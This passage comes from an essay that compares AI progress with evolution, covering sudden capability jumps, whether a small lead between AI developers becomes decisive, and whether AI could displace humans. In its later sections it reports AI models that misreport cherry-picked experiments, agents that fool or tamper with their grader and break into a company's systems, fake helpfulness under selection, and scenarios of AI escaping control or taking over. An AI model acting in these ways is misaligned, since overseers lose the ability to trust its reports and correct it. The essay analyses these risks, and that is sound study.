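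Spiro also found bursts of new designs, with 16 in 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, and 19 in 2021. These are counts of named designs, so they don't show sudden increases in ability. For example, the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement notes that the transformer, on which today's chatbots are based, looks only moderately better than its competitors on researchers' graphs, although the models that followed were useful in new ways. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a clearer case of a jump in ability, at least at a single task. Yudkowsky points out that it contained little new technology but broke the trend in Go performance.

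### How much the human case supports

Human evolution shows that a long series of modest changes to a brain can eventually produce an enormous difference in power, which is a good reason to reject any claim that AI progress *must* be gradual. But it is only weak evidence for a jump at any particular time, because it is a single case, and humans gained their power mainly by accumulating culture, which AI has largely inherited.

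People can also draw very different forecasts from the same history. The economist Robin Hanson counts animal brains, humans, farming and industry as four occasions when growth sped up, and he expects a fifth. He predicts that the economy will eventually take between a week and a month to double, through growth across the whole economy rather than a breakthrough in one project. Yudkowsky objects that everyone who forecasts this way chooses a different set of past events and gets a different answer, but his own comparison of humans with chimpanzees has the same problem.

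Pope is therefore right that evidence about AI itself should count for more, especially tests of whether AI systems can speed up AI research. But past trends can't rule out a threshold. Someone who studied humans 70,000 years ago would have found that their tools had improved only slowly for a very long time, and that record would not have shown how completely people would come to dominate other large animals.

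## Whether a small lead between AI developers would become decisive

If AI progress speeds up sharply, the leading developers might keep pace with each other, or one might pull far ahead. People who expect one to pull far ahead usually argue in two stages. First, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, whoever is ahead when AI systems take over most AI research can turn even a small lead into one that nobody can close, because the best systems improve fastest. Shortages of chips or energy would not hold the leader back for long, because its AI could help design better chips and produce them faster. Second, the leader uses its AI to develop weapons, cyberattacks or automated industry that its rivals can't match.

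Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once predicted in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* adds that this prospect gives companies a strong incentive to remove people from the research process. Those models now exist, so there is some evidence to test the prediction against, but the later cycles have barely begun.

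### How a 10% lead grows or shrinks

Suppose two developers start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1.0, and each one's capability x grows at the rate

dx/dt = xᵖ.

The exponent p measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If p = 1, growth is proportional to capability, so both developers grow by the same percentage and the leader stays 10% ahead.

If p = 2, the growth rate is proportional to the square of capability, and the solution is x = x₀/(1 − x₀t), where x₀ is the starting level. By time 0.9, the leader has grown from 1.1 to 110 and the follower from 1 to 10, so the leader is 11 times as capable. If p = 0.5, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of capability. By time 10, the leader has reached about 36.6 and the follower 36.0, so the lead has shrunk from 10% to less than 2%.

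| Time | Leader's capability divided by follower's, p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 11 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 1.10 | none (both infinite by time 1) |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so in the last column some limit would have to intervene.

A lead in capability therefore differs from a selection coefficient. A bacterium with a 1% advantage gains on its rivals every generation because it multiplies faster, whereas a developer that is 10% ahead gains only if p is above 1, meaning that being ahead makes it grow by a larger percentage. The closest biological match is the pair of species that poison each other, in which a 51:49 majority grew into near-total dominance.

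In all three columns, the follower reaches the same levels as the leader after a fixed delay of 0.09 to 0.10 units of time, because it grows by the same equation from a slightly lower starting point. Stronger feedback doesn't lengthen this delay, but the leader gains more during it. If some limit stopped both developers at 110, the follower would get there 0.09 units after the leader. So unless the leader also has more resources, a four-month lead stays four months long, and it is decisive only if the leader can do something in that time that its rival can't undo.

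A four-month lead is a bigger advantage when progress is faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the best models have been improving as if the computing power used for training grew more than 30-fold each year. Actual computing power grew about 4.5-fold a year, and better methods account for the rest. At 30-fold a year, a four-month lead is equivalent to having about 3 times as much computing power. If progress were twice as fast, it would be equivalent to having nearly 10 times as much.

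### Which kind of feedback AI research has

Economists who study this question estimate a number called r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. In the simplest model, AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, and

p = 2 − 1/r.

If r = 1, then p = 1 and leads neither grow nor shrink. If r = 2, then p = 1.5 and a 10% lead grows, but slowly at first. The leader becomes 11 times as capable as the follower only after the follower has improved about 225-fold, compared with tenfold when p = 2. For p to reach 2, new ideas would have to stay as easy to find as ever, even as people or machines found more of them.

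*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Each range includes values below 1, though a good part of it lies above 1, and the data on research effort and its results are poor. These estimates don't rule out a widening lead or show that one is likely.

The best look inside a developer so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a broad index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including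 other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if AI progress has doubled in speed. Suppose half of past progress came from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power keeps growing as before and total progress doubles, methods must be improving three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three. Better methods require both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing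 power, the amount of work must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, so she puts the present increase in work at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

Cotra concludes that the acceleration could compound extremely fast, and that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But her square-root rule makes small leads less valuable. If one developer's AI helps its researchers 10% less than a rival's, that developer finds better methods only about 5% more slowly. If research depends that heavily on experiments, a lead widens only if r exceeds 2, unless better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

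A more direct test suggests that AI can't yet do the whole job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training AI. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a technique people had recently published, which neither model had seen. In that technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

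Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slower training, and it seems to have done so by reusing older methods. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Newer models that had probably memorised the human technique still failed to match it, so the models had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

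These results don't contradict METR's, because an AI that writes code and runs experiments can make researchers much faster without being able to finish a project alone. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar pattern in two case studies, with agents making progress where success is easy to verify but not yet on open-ended questions. However, Epoch AI tested only one research problem, and the models it used are no longer the newest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

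METR compared Anthropic only with its own past, so its comparison can't show whether Anthropic is pulling away from other developers. If OpenAI and Google sped up by the same amount, nobody's lead, measured in months, has changed. Up to the spring of 2026, public scores showed little sign that any developer was pulling away. On Epoch AI's general index, the top score passed from Google to OpenAI, back to Google, and then to OpenAI again between November 2025 and March 2026. Each time, the new leader was ahead by only about one point, well within the margin of error.

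### Copying an advantage

AI developers can acquire their rivals' advantages, much as wild *E. coli* acquired from other bacteria the ability to use citrate. They can use methods that others have published. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. They can also hire people who already know how something works, or those people can start a rival company, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic in 2021. Another method is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This requires only access to the stronger model, though the copy rarely surpasses the original. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

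In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities, and published an account of how it had trained R1. DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train smaller models.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. They think newer open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because these can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion.

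Several groups have estimated how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives a British government institute's figure for cyber abilities, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several others.

| Ability | Months behind | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| General index | 3 | Epoch AI, earlier estimate |
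| General index | 4 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Cyber | 4–7 | Semafor, August 2026 |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | about 7 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Cyber | 6–7 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

The larger figures come from narrower tests, so the table doesn't show that the followers are falling behind. The two figures for the general index can be compared with each other, but a change of one month means little when the scores are so uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, a little below a Google model released five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2, but the plausible ranges for the two April models' scores overlap.

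Benchmarks may also make trailing developers look closer to the leaders than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks don't measure well.

Copying can hold back even strong feedback. Take p = 2 again, and suppose that the follower also closes the gap by copying:

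dx/dt = x² + 5(y − x),

where x is the follower's capability, y is the leader's, and 5 is the speed of copying. The lead now shrinks until the follower reaches 5, by which time it has fallen from 10% to about 1%. Only then does it start to widen, because each developer's own research has become faster than copying. Without copying, the leader becomes twice as capable as the follower when it reaches a level of 11. With copying, this happens only when the leader reaches about 1,200.

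The copying speed of 5 is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. Still, the result shows that copying can protect followers through a long period of acceleration, then quite suddenly stop protecting them if research becomes fast enough and copying doesn't speed up too.

### Keeping the best models in-house

Rivals can't distil a model they have no access to. If a developer uses its best model only for its own research for six months, rivals who are four months behind the best public model are ten months behind that developer.

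This is already happening to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have seen one jump and otherwise steady progress. Steady acceleration shows up once METR includes unreleased models. So every estimate in the table measures the gap to the leaders' released models, and the gap to the models they have internally is probably larger.

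Methods are also getting harder to copy. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This stated aim is good evidence that Anthropic thinks rivals could still catch up by copying.

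However, a company that withholds its best model gives up some of the income it needs to buy chips. Chips require enormous sums, and developers earn much of this money by selling access to their models. Withholding the best model also gives customers a reason to try a competitor whose public model is now better, and it doesn't stop employees from leaving with what they know. It makes most sense for a company that expects its internal model to improve its research so much that a few months of lost sales won't matter. A leader that expected a small lead to become decisive would therefore have the strongest reason to stop competitors from copying it, which would make that outcome more likely.

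### Customers, chips and power

One species excludes another only if their niches overlap enough, and the smaller its advantage, the more overlap it needs. It therefore matters how far AI developers depend on the same things. Their customers differ somewhat. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) scores models on capability, trustworthiness, cost and compliance with local rules, with different weights for different users. In its example, a regulated European bank gives 65% of the weight to trust and compliance, while a Silicon Valley start-up gives 45% to capability alone. The start-up could easily choose a slightly more capable model that the bank would reject. But the weights are invented for illustration, and two of the paper's authors work for a company called Ekta, so the example describes how niches might separate and isn't evidence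 that they have.

Interconnects expects closed models to dominate in work where one person keeps bringing new kinds of problems, such as assisting office workers. This leaves room for cheaper models in more routine work. A follower that survives on routine work may still lack the money to keep up. Interconnects predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will run into funding trouble first, and that the effect on their models will appear three to nine months later.

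Developers' needs overlap far more than their customers do, since they all need advanced chips and the electricity to run them. A leader whose better models bring in more revenue can buy more chips and widen its lead, even without any feedback from AI research. Suppose p = 1, and extra chips make the leader grow 10% faster than the follower. Its initial lead of 10% then becomes a threefold lead by time 10. This difference in growth rate is much closer to a constant selective advantage than the lead itself is.

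The supply of chips may also determine when greater ability becomes an advantage, just as the supply of iron may have delayed the rise of oxygen. A developer with slightly better methods but half as many chips as its rival would probably lose. AI could eventually help relieve the shortage, as the argument for a runaway leader assumes, but new chip factories and power plants take years to build, so a developer only months ahead would have to win with roughly the hardware that already exists.

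A follower that serves different customers from the leader could still be defeated in other ways. Brown tree snakes eliminated birds on Guam by preying on them rather than competing with them for food. Similarly, a developer or government with a decisive military advantage could defeat its rivals without first taking their customers.

### What a few months could buy

The possible military uses that Amadori and colleagues list would take very different amounts of time. A missile defence strong enough to make nuclear weapons useless would need thousands of interceptors, and therefore factories, materials and tests, so a leader that designed one in a month could still need years to build it. Cyberattacks need much less construction, so they are the most likely way for a short lead to become decisive. The two-developer example keeps the delay fixed by assuming that the follower is free to continue,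 and that assumption would fail if the leader could disable its rivals' data centres.

The comparison with evolution fails here because rivals would probably respond before a small lead became decisive. The other bacteria in Lenski's flask could not know that a lineage had begun to use citrate, or prepare for what it would do next. AI developers say openly that they are building automated researchers, so competitors can imitate them, pool their chips, merge or ask a government for help. The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later, using a design that spies had helped it copy.

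Foresight helps leaders too. Bacteria release useful genes without regard to who picks them up, whereas a company can decide what to publish, whom to sell to and which engineers to pay more. It can also lobby for laws that hold its rivals back.

On present evidence, feedback alone is unlikely to make a small lead decisive soon. People still do essential parts of the research, the developer with the best public model has changed repeatedly, and followers have stayed within months of the leader. A small lead would be more likely to become decisive if AI began to complete research projects by itself while the leader kept its best models secret and bought a growing share of the chips. Rivals could probably still catch up if only one of these things happened, but all three together could block most of the ways to do so.

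Governments could keep some of those routes open, although they don't always want to. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022 to try to preserve a lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends the opposite among allies, with data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries and the best AI kept available to many parties.

Governments may act too slowly, because their procedures don't speed up when technology does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by imagining the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Officials might not even know that a lead was widening. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant warning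 sign of rapid gains, but developers are best placed to measure it, and competition gives them reasons not to share the results. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read METR's unredacted report.

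## Whether AI systems could displace people as newcomers displaced residents

In the third argument about AI, humanity is the resident and AI is the newcomer. Whether the history of life supports this argument depends on how often capable newcomers displace residents and how closely our position resembles that of the residents who lost.

### Turning past cases into probabilities

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to estimate the odds from such cases. It finds reference classes, which are sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to, and counts how often those events ended badly. One class contains newly capable species. Others include known threats to human survival (such as asteroids), inventions that once looked dangerous, the power of governments and companies, and faulty products.

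For newly capable species, the estimated share of other species that die out ranges from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7%. The newcomers capture an average of 6% of the available resources. Across all the classes, the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the estimated share of the resources humans control today that AI would control ranges from 5% to 60%. Freitas-Groff offered these figures as rough starting points for others to adjust. They leave out everything people have learned about AI since 2023, so they are now mostly of historical interest, but the calculation shows how much such estimates depend on judgement.

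The estimates for species rest largely on one case, the loss of large animals after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff knew of no other ape or primate that had caused extinctions, so he divided the human figure by the number of species in each group.

| Newcomer | Average share of large-animal species lost |
|---|---|
| Modern humans | 50% |
| One of the 8 great ape species | 6.25% |
| One of the 450 primate species | 0.11% |

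All three rows use the same data, but the top figure is 450 times the bottom one. Dividing makes sense if AI is like any other animal that is cleverer than its neighbours. Freitas-Groff quotes the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. But if AI can do everything people can do, humans are a more relevant comparison than the average ape, and that reference class has only one member.

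The estimate also depends on the kind of average used. The ordinary average of 50% and 0.11% is about 25%. A geometric average, which gives very small numbers more influence, is about 3% when calculated from the odds, as Freitas-Groff does. For the whole class of species, using the geometric average cuts the extinction estimate from 6.7% to 0.5%.

The weight given to each class matters even more. Known threats to human survival average 0.005%, less than a thousandth of the figure for species. The combined estimate is 3.3% if the two classes get equal weight, and 0.7% if species get only a tenth of the total weight.

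Humans took thousands of years to eliminate the large animals, so Freitas-Groff also had to decide how fast AI would act. He gave half the weight to calendar time, in which a newcomer like us would cause almost no extinctions in fifty years. He gave the other half to computing time, in which AI could do as much thinking in those fifty years as humanity did in all of its history. Using calendar time alone would cut the human-based estimates to zero.

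Even a perfect count of lost species would not give the odds for humanity, because humans are not typical large animals. There are more than eight billion of us, and we live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. The estimates of AI control are also hard to interpret, because they rely partly on the share of spending and assets that governments and companies control, and people run those organisations.

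### The other humans

Extinct human relatives may be a closer comparison than mammoths or giant sloths. Neanderthals needed nearly everything modern humans needed, and people may similarly compete with AI for work and influence.

This class is tiny, and its death rate depends on which species you include. On one rough count, our genus has contained about 18 other species, and modern humans may have eliminated one or two of them, or 6% to 11%. But most of the 18 probably never met modern humans. At least three other kinds of human were alive within the past 100,000 years: Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia. All three are extinct, so the rate could be as high as 100%, although the cause is uncertain for *Homo floresiensis*, and Neanderthals and Denisovans left some of their DNA in us.

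### What lists of conquests leave out

People also argue from historical precedent that a newcomer with better planning and coordination can seize a few points of control and then rule a much larger society. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men, and the Spanish then took over an empire of millions. Hernán Cortés had defeated the Aztecs a decade earlier with a small expedition. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and came to have its own army, taxes and courts across much of India.

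These cases show that a small group can take over a large society, but that it needs more than its own abilities to do so. Pizarro arrived after an epidemic and a civil war, and Cortés had many thousands of local allies. An AI system seeking power might likewise depend on people who expected to gain by helping it.

But a list of famous winners can't show how likely a takeover is, because it leaves out newcomers who had similar advantages and failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, another Spanish conquistador, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. Only four of them are known to have survived. The Norse had iron weapons when they reached North America around the year 1000, but they soon left. The Normans conquered England in 1066 but failed to conquer the Byzantine Empire in the 1080s.

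Ten famous takeovers could be the successes from 20 attempts or from 1,000, so we can't infer from them how often attempts succeed. Rabbits in Australia and tree snakes on Guam are also a small and unusual sample, since most introduced species have done no recorded harm.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that self-spreading viruses and worms have circulated since the 1980s, with billions of machines to infect, and have not taken over the internet. The security industry kept adapting to them. This is good evidence that the ability to spread is not enough for a takeover, but it is weaker evidence about advanced AI, because worms can't plan or do research.

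### Different diets, shared resources

Machines and people both need electricity, metals and land, but only people need food and oxygen. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* (2023) offers this difference as a reason for some hope, because new ways of living seldom eliminate all the old ones. Bacteria, for example, are still everywhere long after animals and plants evolved.

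A partly separate niche protects a resident only if the newcomer's advantage is not too large. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a newcomer whose niche overlap with the resident is 0.2 must be more than five times as strong a competitor to drive the resident out. Few plants or animals have an advantage that large, but advanced AI might. Nobody has measured the niche overlap between people and AI or their relative competitive strength, so we can't use the equations to predict whether AI could displace people. Separate diets don't always help either, as they didn't protect Guam's birds from the snakes that ate them.

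Most people buy their food instead of growing it, so AI could take away their means of getting food by competing for their jobs, even though it doesn't eat. Whether people went hungry would depend on who owned the AI and how governments shared what it produced. Ownership and government redistribution have no close parallel among other species.

### Who controls reproduction

AI developers decide which models to train, copy and retire, whereas the residents displaced by cyanobacteria, tree snakes and modern humans did not choose to let them multiply. Developers also introduce AI deliberately and in large numbers. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) notes that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematics problem. The usual reasons why introduced species fail to establish themselves, such as small numbers and bad luck, therefore hardly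 apply to AI. It remains uncertain whether AI will escape its developers' control.

An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses dogs as an example of domestication. People usually kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding, so dogs have evolved to be fairly safe companions. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Simon Friederich, argues that AI evolution has so far resembled domestication, but accepts that superintelligent AI systems could be a grave danger if they went feral and competed without human supervision.

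Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry are more worried. Their 2026 paper, as summarised in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without people choosing. They worry partly about speed. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI can pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design, whereas organisms have to wait for useful mutations. They want people to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

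Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage of the methods used in cutting-edge AI development. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that a threat this serious justifies precautions before anyone is certain. Both sides think uncontrolled AI evolution would be dangerous but disagree about how close it is. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators would need a measurable test of when an AI system is evolvable enough to require such precautions.

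Breeders can also select for the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao model developers who make fewer copies of AI systems that seem to serve themselves. A system can respond by really helping people (which reduces its copies by 10% in their example), by only appearing to help (15%), or by reproducing outside the developers' control (20%). Developers misjudge one system in ten. A penalty below about 12% doesn't make helping worthwhile. Above about 56%, faking is the best strategy, because developers sometimes punish honest systems by mistake but never catch the fakes. These numbers are invented, but the general problem is real, and better testing would reduce it more than harsher penalties would.

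AI systems have already tried to deceive their evaluators. Lo and Zhao describe a test at OpenAI in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A feral AI would need some of the same abilities, although using them in this way is not the same as reproducing in the wild.

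### Does AI need a will to survive?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that chatbots would try to displace anyone. Living things die unless they keep feeding and repairing themselves, so natural selection has given them a drive to survive and compete. Heylighen argues that chatbots lack any drive to preserve themselves or dominate others because they get their goals from users' requests, and that they absorb human values from their training text.

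This is a good reason not to assume that AI will have an animal's instincts. But takeovers don't require a wish to dominate. Cyanobacteria had no goals, and the agents at OpenAI could do damage while pursuing a good score. People can also give AI harmful aims. Scientific American suggests that the most immediate danger may come from machines combined with people who want power. Designers' ability to shape AI's aims is a real difference from biology, but it protects people only if the designers succeed and have good aims themselves.

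### How long AI will need people

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us, as we depend on "the lower animals". For now, AI does depend on people to mine the metals, make the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres. But people depend on chickens and often treat them badly, so Butler's comparison is less reassuring than he intended.

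Lo and Zhao tested a version of Butler's idea. In their model, copies of the same AI system share software and hardware, so one failure can disable many of them at once. People then repair some of the copies and try to favour those that have been helpful. Being helpful costs a system some growth in normal times but works like insurance against failures. If p is the chance of a failure in each AI generation and c is the cost of helping, natural selection favours spending this share of activity on helping people:

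p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) / (2s − 1).

Here s is how accurately people tell helpful systems from selfish ones (0.5 is chance), and h is the AI's ability to repair itself relative to people's ability to repair it. If the result is negative, selection favours no help at all. The table uses p = 0.1 and c = 0.2.

| Accuracy (s) | No self-repair (h = 0) | h = 0.1 | h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 41% | 23% |
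| 0.9 | 39% | 28% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 5% | 0% |

A little independence therefore removes much of the incentive to help. A growing AI population can have the same effect. If people can make only a fixed number of repairs, doubling the number of AI systems doubles h, even if none of them gets better at repairing itself.

Even if AI helps people, it may not help enough to sustain their population. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, the human population eventually shrinks as AI becomes more common unless AI spends at least 32% of its activity on helping people. But AI that can't repair itself at all can't wipe people out, because as people decline, its failures go unrepaired, the AI population collapses and people recover.

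If AI can recover by itself, chance can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran the model 1,000 times from the same starting point, and people came out ahead in 52% of the runs. In one run, five early failures slowed the AI population enough for the human population to grow and strengthen the incentive to help. In another, only one early failure occurred, and people died out. This is another case of bistability. The 52% depends on the values chosen for the model and is not a forecast.

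The model probably overstates how much helpfulness limits the spread of today's AI systems. Developers make more copies of systems that customers find useful, so helping people currently increases a system's numbers. These results leave out such rewards, which Lo and Zhao say can make selection favour complete helpfulness if they are large enough and well targeted. The model best fits a future in which AI runs much of its own industry and no longer needs customers.

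### Dogs, merged cells and reserves

Rather than AI displacing people, the two might remain useful to each other, which biologists call mutualism when it occurs between species. Dogs, for example, descend from wolves, which hunted some of the same animals as people. There are now several hundred million dogs but only about a quarter of a million wolves.

Dogs have become very successful by being useful to a more powerful species, but they have lost control over where they live and whether they breed. If AI came to control most resources, that would be a takeover by the definition used for other species, even if it kept people comfortable. People might not object to every such arrangement, but they would have little say in whether it continued.

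Dependence can be dangerous for the stronger partner too. By the 1840s, much of Ireland's population relied on a single potato variety, the Lumper. When blight destroyed the crop, about a million people died. A society that relied on AI for food, power and medicine could be similarly vulnerable if one fault disabled many copies of the same system.

People and AI might also merge. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg propose that the two could become so dependent on each other that natural selection would act on them as one unit (Santa Fe Institute, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, 2025). The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares such a merger to the fusion of two microbes that produced complex cells.

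Such a merger can be unequal. The chloroplasts in plants descend from captured cyanobacteria and can no longer live outside their host cells. People and AI have not come close to merging in this sense. A child doesn't inherit its parents' AI system, and anyone can switch to a different one, so natural selection has no lasting pair of person and AI system to act on.

A third possibility is confinement. People might restrict AI to certain tasks and computers, much as early cyanobacteria may have remained in lakes and rivers before they spread through the ocean. People could also end up confined. In a scenario from Scientific American, machines leave the Earth to us while they mine the outer planets. But we would keep the Earth only as long as the more powerful machines left it alone, just as wild gorillas depend on people to leave them alone.

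### When competition decides

People could lose control even if no human or machine wants that. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is his main historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land. Farmers therefore tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

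Scientific American gives an AI version, in which machines do all the useful work in two countries. One country devotes itself to keeping its people happy, while the other puts more of its resources into growth and technology. The second becomes more powerful and might eventually take over the first. If their economies started out equal and the first grew by 18% a year and the second by 20%, the second's would be 2.3 times as large after 50 years and 29 times as large after 200. But the countries, like rival AI developers, could see the gap growing and agree to stop it.

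Assadi considers three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation between states, or weapons technology that makes defence much easier than attack. The last would let a country fall behind economically without losing its independence. If each had an independent 50% chance of arising, the chance of getting none would be 12.5%. To bring that down to 1%, each would need a chance of nearly 80%. Assadi finds it hard to see how people could choose their future if none of the three arises, so anyone who dismisses the danger has to be very confident about at least one.

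Assadi points out that technology has been changing too quickly for competition to weed out inefficient customs. Many countries tightly restrict nuclear power, for instance, which he thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage. The survival of such customs doesn't show that competition has lost much of its force. If progress slowed down, competition would have longer to act, as it did on hunter-gatherers.

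AI could also make it easier for people to choose their future. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi suggests that AI systems with stable goals could enforce rules indefinitely, since they don't age and people could restore them from an earlier copy if their goals drifted. He would count this as humanity choosing its future even if only some people had chosen those goals.
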